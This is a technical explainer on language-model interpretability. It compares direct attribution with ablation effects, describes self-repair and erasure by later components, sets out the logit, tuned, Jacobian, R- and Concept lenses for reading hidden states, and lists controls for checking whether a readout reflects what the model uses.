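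### Direct and total effects

Direct attribution measures how a component's output affects the logits through the residual stream alone. It misses any effect that comes from later layers using that output. For example, anything the model computes at an earlier position can affect the last position's logits only through attention, so its direct contribution to them is zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

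McGrath and colleagues describe the distinction with two terms from causal inference. The direct effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when everything downstream recomputes its output. If the norm's scale is fixed, the direct effect of replacing an output with zeros is minus the contribution attributed to it.

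In the small model, the total effect of zeroing layer 2 depends on layer 3. If layer 3 adds (4, −1) as before, the final difference between the cities falls by 0.13. If layer 3 relied on layer 2's output and now adds nothing, the difference falls by 2.58. If layer 3 adds (6, −1) instead, the final state is (6, 1) again and the difference doesn't fall. Layer 2's direct attribution is 0.47 in all three cases.

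McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete. They replaced each layer's attention or MLP output with outputs from 15 other prompts and recorded the logit of the model's top token. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later components. The early layers were an exception, with large total effects and almost no direct ones.

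### Compensation after an ablation

Later components had changed their outputs. In one of McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating the attention step of layer 18 made the attention step of layer 20 contribute more to the same token. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had in the intact run. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

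The two mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. Suppose that head A contributes 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP, reacting to A, contributes −0.7. Ablating A removes both contributions, and the logit falls by 0.3. Now suppose that A contributes 1.0 and a backup head contributes 0.7, but only when A is ablated. The logit again falls by 0.3. The direct attribution for A is 1.0 in both cases, so neither measure of A can distinguish them. Yet in the intact model, A and the component that reacts to it together add 0.3 to the logit in the first case and 1.0 in the second. To tell the cases apart, one has to repeat the direct attribution for all later components in the ablated run, as McGrath and colleagues did, and check whether a negative contribution shrank or a positive one grew.

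Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, in several model families. The amount varied so much between tokens that they rejected any rule of the form "late heads are 70% repaired". On some tokens, the correct logit rose after the ablation.

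Part of this needs no later head or neuron at all. Removing a component usually shortens the final hidden state, and the final norm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the logits that remain. With $\sigma'$ for the scale after the ablation, and no other changes downstream,

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect at the original scale. That explains the 0.13 in the small model. Without layer 2 the final state is (4, 1), the scale drops from 4.30 to 2.92, and the formula gives 0.553 − 0.686 = −0.133 instead of the −0.47 that attribution would suggest. Real models have many more components, so the ratio is much closer to 1, but a ratio of 1.02 on a logit of 15 already restores 0.3.

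Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they present the figure as a rough indication. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. They therefore advise against zero ablation, and suggest freezing the norm's scale as another option.

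It is still unclear why models compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. One early suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it only if earlier heads haven't. But they also note that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups, which counts against this idea.

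Underestimating effects is a limited problem when the goal is only to find which components matter at all. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, and they still stand out when much of their effect goes unmeasured. Rankings among moderately important components are much less reliable.

### Erasure in an ordinary run

Compensation distorts ablations, but attribution can mislead even without an intervention, when a later component removes what an earlier one added. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a residual state $r$ with the projection ratio, $r \cdot b / \|b\|^2$. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along that direction.

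For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in the third layer added vectors in the opposite direction to the first-layer head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues kept that output out of the six heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore removing the output in response to reading it, rather than just happening to write in the opposite direction.

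They then wrote four prompts that attribution gets wrong. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution credits the first-layer head with a substantial push towards "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts, its credit stayed the same, while the credit of four other highly ranked heads changed drastically. The head produces much the same vector whatever the text is about, and that vector happens to point towards "bottom".

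The attribution is still arithmetically correct here, because the six erasing heads have terms of the opposite sign and the terms of all components sum to the true logit. The mistake is to interpret the first head's term without the terms that cancel it. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one word averages out. Their evidence covers one head in one very small model.

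In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a milder form of cancellation in much larger models. Over about 100,000 tokens, they compared the vectors that different layers add at the same position. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. If two neighbouring additions are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes about a fifth of the first, much less than the near-total erasure in GELU-4L.

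To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the addition entirely, the opposition in some layers turned into support. This resembles self-repair, though they caution that such extreme settings never occur in normal use. Training seems to produce the pattern, since a checkpoint of OLMo 7B at 5% of its training didn't have it and one at 21% did.

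They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a word that appears in one row of a lens chart and disappears in the next could be one of the removed candidates. However, the cosines compare whole vectors, and much of a hidden state hardly affects the logits, so they don't show how often this happens in a lens readout. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern altogether, which is a reason not to generalise from charts of GPT-2.

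### An answer that seems to disappear in the last layers

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) applied several of these methods to counting letters, a task on which small open models do badly. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were 1, 2 or 3 in equal proportions, and most of the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread about evenly.

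The count could still be recovered from the hidden states. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input, for each layer and letter. At the last token of the word, the probes predicted the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, for words not in their training data. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, apparently because some of the information had been lost between the two positions.

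They then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention step and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns. Datta and colleagues conclude that late components actively suppress an answer the model has already computed.

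The probe evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than the lens evidence for the second. The gap between the lens probabilities of the wrong and correct digits can widen without any suppression of the correct one. Suppose the lens gives the wrong digit a probability of 0.01 and the correct digit 0.005 before the last layer, then 0.5 and 0.25 after it. The gap has grown from 0.005 to 0.25, but the correct digit has become fifty times as likely and the logit difference between the two hasn't changed. The averages also come from about 100 prompts that the models answered wrongly, so the final gap had to favour the wrong digit.

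Activation patching gave some support for late suppression, mainly from one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that made the correct answer less likely, but Datta and colleagues call the method less precise here. In Chinchilla, late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit on facts the model got right, so late suppression alone doesn't explain a wrong answer.

Measuring the last MLP's direct contribution to the correct digit's logit minus the wrong digit's would avoid the problem with the gap. Ablating that MLP would be a further check, and the result would be unusually easy to interpret because only the final norm comes after it and could compensate. The main text doesn't report this ablation.

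### Which measure to use

The logit lens, or its change from one layer to the next, is useful for questions about depth, such as the layer at which the output head would first rank a token highly. Direct attribution shows which components raise the final logit and which lower it. Only an intervention can show whether the model's prediction depends on a component.

Running both attribution and ablation is often useful because disagreements between them are informative. A component with little direct attribution but a large ablation effect probably supplies something that later layers use. If the attribution is large but the ablation effect is small, the cause may be a backup, an erasing component or the norm. Repeating the attribution in the ablated run will usually show which of these it is.

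Testing whether the model needs a component is also different from testing whether a set of components is enough. In a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, Oskin found that 53 neurons and attention channels carried 90% of a prediction by attribution. Removing 13 of them changed the answer. The model still produced the same token when Oskin kept only 8 and set all the others to zero at the position where the model predicts. In 115 predictions, 8 randomly chosen ones never reproduced the token. In twelve models from other developers, the sufficient set had between 2 and 16 members. These sets are sufficient only at the predicting position. The rest of the network kept running at all earlier positions, and the few remaining attention channels could still use the results.

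## Choosing a corrected lens when early layers are unreadable

In some models, the logit lens gives nonsense readouts for most of the network. Researchers have proposed two main corrections, the tuned lens in 2023 and the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Both multiply the hidden state by a matrix before it reaches the output head. The tuned lens uses the matrix that best predicts the model's output, while the Jacobian lens uses one that measures the average effect of a small change in the hidden state. The two lenses often give different readouts of the same vector.

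### How the logit lens fails

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-documented failures of the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, an improved logit lens that runs the model's last layer on each hidden state before decoding it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers, so a chart of either model largely repeats the prompt.

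A bias towards certain tokens is harder to notice. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the final output and once for the lens at each layer. If the final output gives "the" an average of 4% and the lens gives it 0.1%, the lens underrates "the" in general. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. With a bias this large, a change between two rows of a chart may only mean that the lens is less biased at the later layer.

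Belrose and colleagues give two causes of unreadable early layers. First, later layers add vectors whose average is not zero, and the lens leaves out this average. Second, the same information takes a different form at different layers, which is called representation drift. In Pythia 12B, the covariance matrices of the hidden states (which describe how their coordinates vary together) were less similar for layers that were farther apart. This trend became visible only after Belrose and colleagues removed two coordinates with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4.

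### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has a correction for each cause:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ replaces the missing average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. Initially, neither has any effect. Training then adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence $D(p^L\,\|\,p^l_{\mathrm{tuned}})$ over a large sample of text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the next word in the text, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model has not learned.

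Belrose and colleagues trained their lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in total. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the matrix $A_l$ has 16.8 million entries per layer. A separate unembedding for each layer would have at least twelve times as many. In their experience, it also took longer to train and often performed worse.

In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and much less bias than the logit lens. A matrix and vector trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest penalty. The penalty was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78, which supports the drift explanation. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text,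 its output was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data there was no significant difference.

These results made the tuned lens the obvious replacement for the logit lens in 2023, but nearly all of them measure how well the lens predicts the model's output, which is what it was trained to do. One experiment instead identified the directions in the model's hidden states that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, so the lens was not relying only on irrelevant correlations.

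### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different criterion, developed at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state changes per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of an earlier one. The lens uses one averaged Jacobian per layer:

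$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h)\,W_U\big).$$

The average runs over the position $t$ of the hidden state, the positions $t'$ from there to the end of the text, and many prompts. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a vector's general tendency to make the model say "Mars" with effects specific to that prompt. Later positions matter because a word can become relevant long before the model outputs it. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it would be an unlikely next word.

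If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that the remaining layers pass every direction on unchanged. Replacing the fitted matrix with the identity is also a useful test of the code, because it should reproduce the logit lens chart exactly.

In the small model from the previous sections, the hidden state after layer 1 is (0, 2), and the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 0.19. Suppose that one unit of the second coordinate at layer 1 becomes, on average, two units of the first coordinate and half a unit of the second by the last layer. The Jacobian lens then converts (0, 2) to (4, 1) and gives "Paris" 0.71. A tuned lens with $A$ equal to the identity and $b = (4, -1)$ also produces (4, 1), so its readout is the same. But if the hidden state is (0, −2), the Jacobian lens ranks "the" first, while the tuned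 lens still gives "Paris" 0.72 because it adds the same $b$ to every hidden state.

### Fitting the Jacobian lens

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the hidden states.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final hidden state and run a backward pass, the procedure that training uses to calculate derivatives. Starting it from every position at once gives each earlier hidden state the sum of its effects on the same and all later positions.
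3. Repeat this for every coordinate. A model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, which software can run in batches.
4. Average over positions, then over prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. With 4,096 coordinates, this would take about 4.1 million backward passes, compared with about 41,000 for 10 prompts. Ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses at recovering intermediate concepts, and more data brought only modest gains. Nanda fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 4 prompts in about an hour on eight H200 processors, but did not check it thoroughly. Once a lens is fitted, each readout requires one extra matrix multiplication.

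*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight and all prompts have the same length, summing only multiplies $J_l$ by a constant, which the final norm removes. If the formula instead averages over the later positions separately for each $t$ first, the two matrices differ by more than a constant factor. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose hidden states have atypical statistics.

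Gurnee and colleagues also tried other versions. Their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass could make the lens directions more influential in ablations. Using medians instead of means, or leaving out outliers, made little difference. The choice of later positions seems to matter more. According to Nanda's reading of their results, versions that use only the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens on these tests.

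### Recovering words the model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew an intermediate concept in advance, which was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. Blank and colleagues later built a similar collection in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026). The table's examples come from that collection, except the arithmetic one, which is adapted from Nanda's review. The last column gives the original comparison by Gurnee and colleagues.

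| Prompt set | Example | Concept to recover | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | Modest |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers holding up their phones | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | The Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial |
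| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

A lens recovered a concept at $k$ if the concept appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored below the other two. On association and poetry, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token did not train it to show "fame" or "dog".

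On a question similar to the one about the fourth planet, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in its list at some layers, so a chart of only the top tokens would have omitted it.

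The score counts only whether the expected concept appears near the top of a readout. It doesn't penalize a lens for also ranking many irrelevant words highly, and checking every layer gives the concept many chances to appear. The test therefore doesn't show how often a surprising word in a readout is a false positive, which matters a great deal to anyone who doesn't know the intermediate concept in advance.

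Two interventions tested whether the lens directions affect the model's output. For every token, each lens has a direction in the hidden state along which that token's score rises. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction. This result is partly expected, because the Jacobian lens's directions are chosen by their effect on the output.

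Swapping concepts is a more specific test. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the components for two intermediate concepts, such as two planets, and checked whether the model gave the answer for the swapped-in concept. In models of three sizes, it did so substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other lenses. A direction that merely disrupted the output would be unlikely to produce the right new answer.

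The ranking reverses when the aim is to predict the model's own output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since a lens that shows "red" at every layer can't also show "Mars". But a Jacobian lens chart shouldn't be used to judge how early the model settles on its answer.

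### Where the tuned lens gets its early predictions

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, although its matrix $A_l$ was effectively the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector $b_l$, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts, so the improvement came from $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. This vector can make the lens favour common tokens and reduce the average error, but it contains no information about the particular hidden state.

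The finding comes from one model and may not hold for every tuned lens. In Belrose and colleagues' chart for GPT-Neo, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens didn't. Users can check their own tuned lens by removing $b_l$ or by replacing the real hidden state with an average one. If the readout hardly changes in the second test, it contains little information about the prompt.

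At later layers, the tuned lens skips ahead for a less obvious reason. Nanda compares it to a linear regression, which would predict the final state from the current one and so include anything that usually follows from it. For example, contexts involving Mars may often lead to "red", and a regression can learn that association. By contrast, a Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change, too small to trigger the further processing that turns "Mars" into "red".

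A mathematical result complicates this explanation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a theorem of Stein's to show that if the inputs to a function follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

For $f(h) = h + h^3$, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 4 if $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If $h$ is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 4, but the regression slope is 2. So, at least in this simplified setting, derivatives and regression give different results only to the extent that hidden states are not Gaussian.

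The theorem treats the final states as a function of one hidden state. In a transformer, they also depend on the hidden states at other positions, which are correlated with that one. Suppose the output is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position and is usually close to $0.8h$. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1 because it holds $c$ fixed, but a regression on $h$ alone gives a coefficient of about 1.8. A regression can therefore attribute information from the rest of the prompt to the hidden state at one position. This would explain at least part of the difference even if every hidden state were Gaussian. The two lenses also have different targets, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token.

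Yan and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian lens fails in early layers because the rest of the network is too nonlinear and the hidden states are too far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error decreased towards the last layer, as expected. The formula for the total error adds an output error to a difference between two matrices. These two terms have different units, so the general trend of the total is more informative than its exact size.

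### Replications outside Anthropic

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 passages of 128 tokens. Anthropic had asked Nanda for the review and shared a draft in advance, but the replication used a different model and new test sets. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The association scores were poor, but Nanda counted this test as a success because it accepted only one answer per passage and related words ranked much higher than other words. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of a mistake in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

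On multihop facts, replacing the intermediate concept had some effect, but replacing the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is close to the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, changing "France" also changes the answer a little, even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. Nanda still accepts the main claims, partly because Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer in Claude's middle layers. In practice, he expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

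GPT-2 is a clearer case against the Jacobian lens. In an informal test, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions later, and in GPT-2 medium its disadvantage was larger for the later of these tokens than for the first.

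This result is consistent with the comparison on Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, and the GPT-2 test didn't cover intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the test gives no reason to use a Jacobian lens on small models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the representations they found depend on model size.

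The GPT-2 test also exposed a weakness of rank-based scores. With all but the largest 1% of the matrix entries set to zero, the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can get a good rank even if its output doesn't depend on its input. Counting the distinct top tokens over a varied set of prompts is a quick way to detect this.

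The choice of rank measure can also change which layer looks most important. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, fitted or reused Jacobian lenses for several open models and compared ways of scoring a concept's rank. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, rank 1 and rank 25 differ by 0.0001 on a percentile scale, so a chart of average percentile can be almost flat at the layers where a concept rises to the top. The effect of asking the model to use a concept peaked at layer 26 when measured by percentile and at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank.

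Mazaheri also warns against comparing the size of $J_l$ across layers. One can rescale the hidden states differently at each layer and adjust the weights so that the network still computes the same function. The readouts stay the same because the final norm removes the scale, but the size of the matrix changes. This affects Yan and colleagues' finding that the total squared size of the Jacobians decreases with depth. It doesn't affect their comparison of position pairs within a layer, where a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total.

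Yan and colleagues then kept only the position pairs with the largest Jacobians. With the top 20%, an average of 22.1 chart cells per prompt had the intermediate concept in their top ten, up from 18.7. With the top 1%, the average fell to 16.5. Most of the gain at 20% came from the multilingual and arithmetic prompts, while results on the multihop prompts got slightly worse. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, so the filter is worth testing on a new model but is not yet a standard setting.

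### Making early layers readable with the R-lens

The Jacobian lens only partly solves this problem, because its readouts were also noisy in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or contain it in a form the lens can't decode. Blank and colleagues support the second explanation for at least some concepts.

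The R-lens uses the same forward pass and averaging as the Jacobian lens but changes the backward pass. It treats the scale in each norm as a constant, simplifies the derivative of the MLP's nonlinear function, and divides the result evenly between the two branches that the MLP multiplies together. These changes should stop errors from growing as the backward pass goes through many layers. They add almost no computation, but the resulting matrix no longer contains the model's exact derivatives.

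For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" after layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it after layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it at that position at any layer. These early appearances don't show that the model has begun to process the question, since the model may associate "sushi" with Japan in any prompt.

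Blank and colleagues also removed the directions for the intermediate concepts on 30 multihop questions, sampling eight answers to each question before and after. Removing the R-lens directions usually reduced accuracy much more than removing those from the Jacobian or logit lens. The exceptions were in two smaller mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their MLPs for each token), when the researchers intervened in the first half of the layers.

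The R-lens's advantage in recovering concepts increased with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest model of either type. For some of the mixture-of-experts models, Blank and colleagues also tried several values of an extra constant in the R-lens, which may have helped it slightly in the comparison. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so readers can try both on those models without fitting them.

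Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another version, the J++-lens, proposed by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group using an R-lens-style backward pass, and combines the eight using weights trained on tasks with known intermediate concepts. Groups with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. This can reduce noise, but it requires labelled examples. Testing the lens on the kinds of tasks used to train its weights would overstate how well it works on others.

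### Concepts longer than one token

All the lenses so far rank entries in the model's vocabulary, so at best they show one part of a concept that takes two tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete a sentence whose answer is "event horizon" and whose unspoken intermediate concept is "black hole". The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally have referred to black coffee. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't fully solve the problem, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

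The tokenizer partly determines what a lens can show. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, so a lens can't show "twenty-two" as a single entry even if the model has a direction for it. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as the one for "what does it mean", and these appeared in its readouts for ambiguous sentences. An English-centred model might have a similar representation but no token that could show it.

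Gong and colleagues proposed the Concept Lens, which takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into phrases, given the original prompt. It then puts each candidate phrase into a fixed sentence, extracts a vector for the phrase from the model's hidden states, and compares that vector with the hidden state under study. A phrase's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to generate it.

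They tested this on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The target phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the method started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. With Template Lens, which compares the hidden state with a prepared list of concepts, the figure was 21.7%. The better result with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens is also evidence for the R-lens from a separate research group.

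Most failures came from the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. A phrase's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't represent it, because the phrase may never have been a candidate.

### Matching the lens to the question

| Question | Lens to use | What to watch for |
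|---|---|---|
| What would the output head predict from this hidden state directly? | Logit lens | Bias towards certain tokens, and unreadable early layers in many models |
| How well can the model's output be predicted at each depth? | Tuned lens | Early predictions that come from $b_l$ alone |
| Which unspoken single-token concepts appear in the middle layers? | Jacobian lens, with the logit lens for comparison | False positives, and little evidence of a benefit in small models |
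| How early does such a concept become readable? | R-lens, with the Jacobian lens for comparison | Words that are merely associated with the current token, and no gain in the smallest models tested |
| Does the hidden state represent a concept of several tokens? | Concept Lens, starting from the R-lens | Correct phrases missing from the list of candidates |

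## Checking whether a readout shows what the model uses

A readout with "Mars" at the top might be used to support three claims. The weakest is that "Mars" can be decoded from the hidden state at that layer. A stronger claim is that changing the hidden state along the "Mars" direction changes the output. The strongest is that the model cannot do the task without that direction. Each claim requires its own test, and a lens chart tests only the weakest.

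Information that can be decoded from a readout may play no part in the model's answer. *What do your logits know?* reports experiments in which vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a blue sphere. Simple classifiers trained on the tuned lens readouts recovered much of the information that the questions didn't ask about, including the object's size or material. A push that changes the output can also mislead, because a large enough push towards "Rugby" may make a model say "Rugby" on a prompt where it would never have used that direction.

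| Claim | Test | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The token is decodable at this layer | Apply the lens, or train a classifier, on many prompts | Matched words, unrelated prompts, an untrained model |
| Changing the direction changes the output | Add the direction, or swap it for another concept's | Matched words, random directions |
| The model needs the direction for the task | Remove it and measure performance | Random directions, other tasks, a check for compensation by later layers |

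A matched word has the same category, a similar frequency and the same number of tokens as the word of interest. For "Mars", it could be "Venus". If "Venus" ranks almost as high on the same prompts, the readout shows only that the topic is planets.

Intervening on random directions shows how much damage any intervention of that size would do. These interventions must change the hidden state by the same amount as the one being tested, because hidden states barely vary along many directions, and removing one of those does almost nothing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter control when analyzing the model's weights. They applied the same random rotation to all the Jacobian lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

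One control is to repeat the readout on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. This matters most for classifiers and tuned lenses, because they can learn to identify words from almost any scrambled version of the input. Any accuracy they reach on the untrained model doesn't depend on what a model learns in training. The control can also help with the plain logit lens. If the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the lens may return the input tokens even on the untrained model, because each random embedding tends to match itself best.

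### Frequent words in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models of up to 8 billion parameters as they predicted the next token of truncated Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers, which have little context, guess common words and later layers refine the guesses.

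The plain logit lens doesn't show this pattern. Its early predictions came mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the plain lens's known failures in early layers. Their explanation is plausible, since tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top 1,000 and a nearly random readout would usually pick one of them. But it means the evidence for early guesses comes from a lens trained to imitate the model's output.

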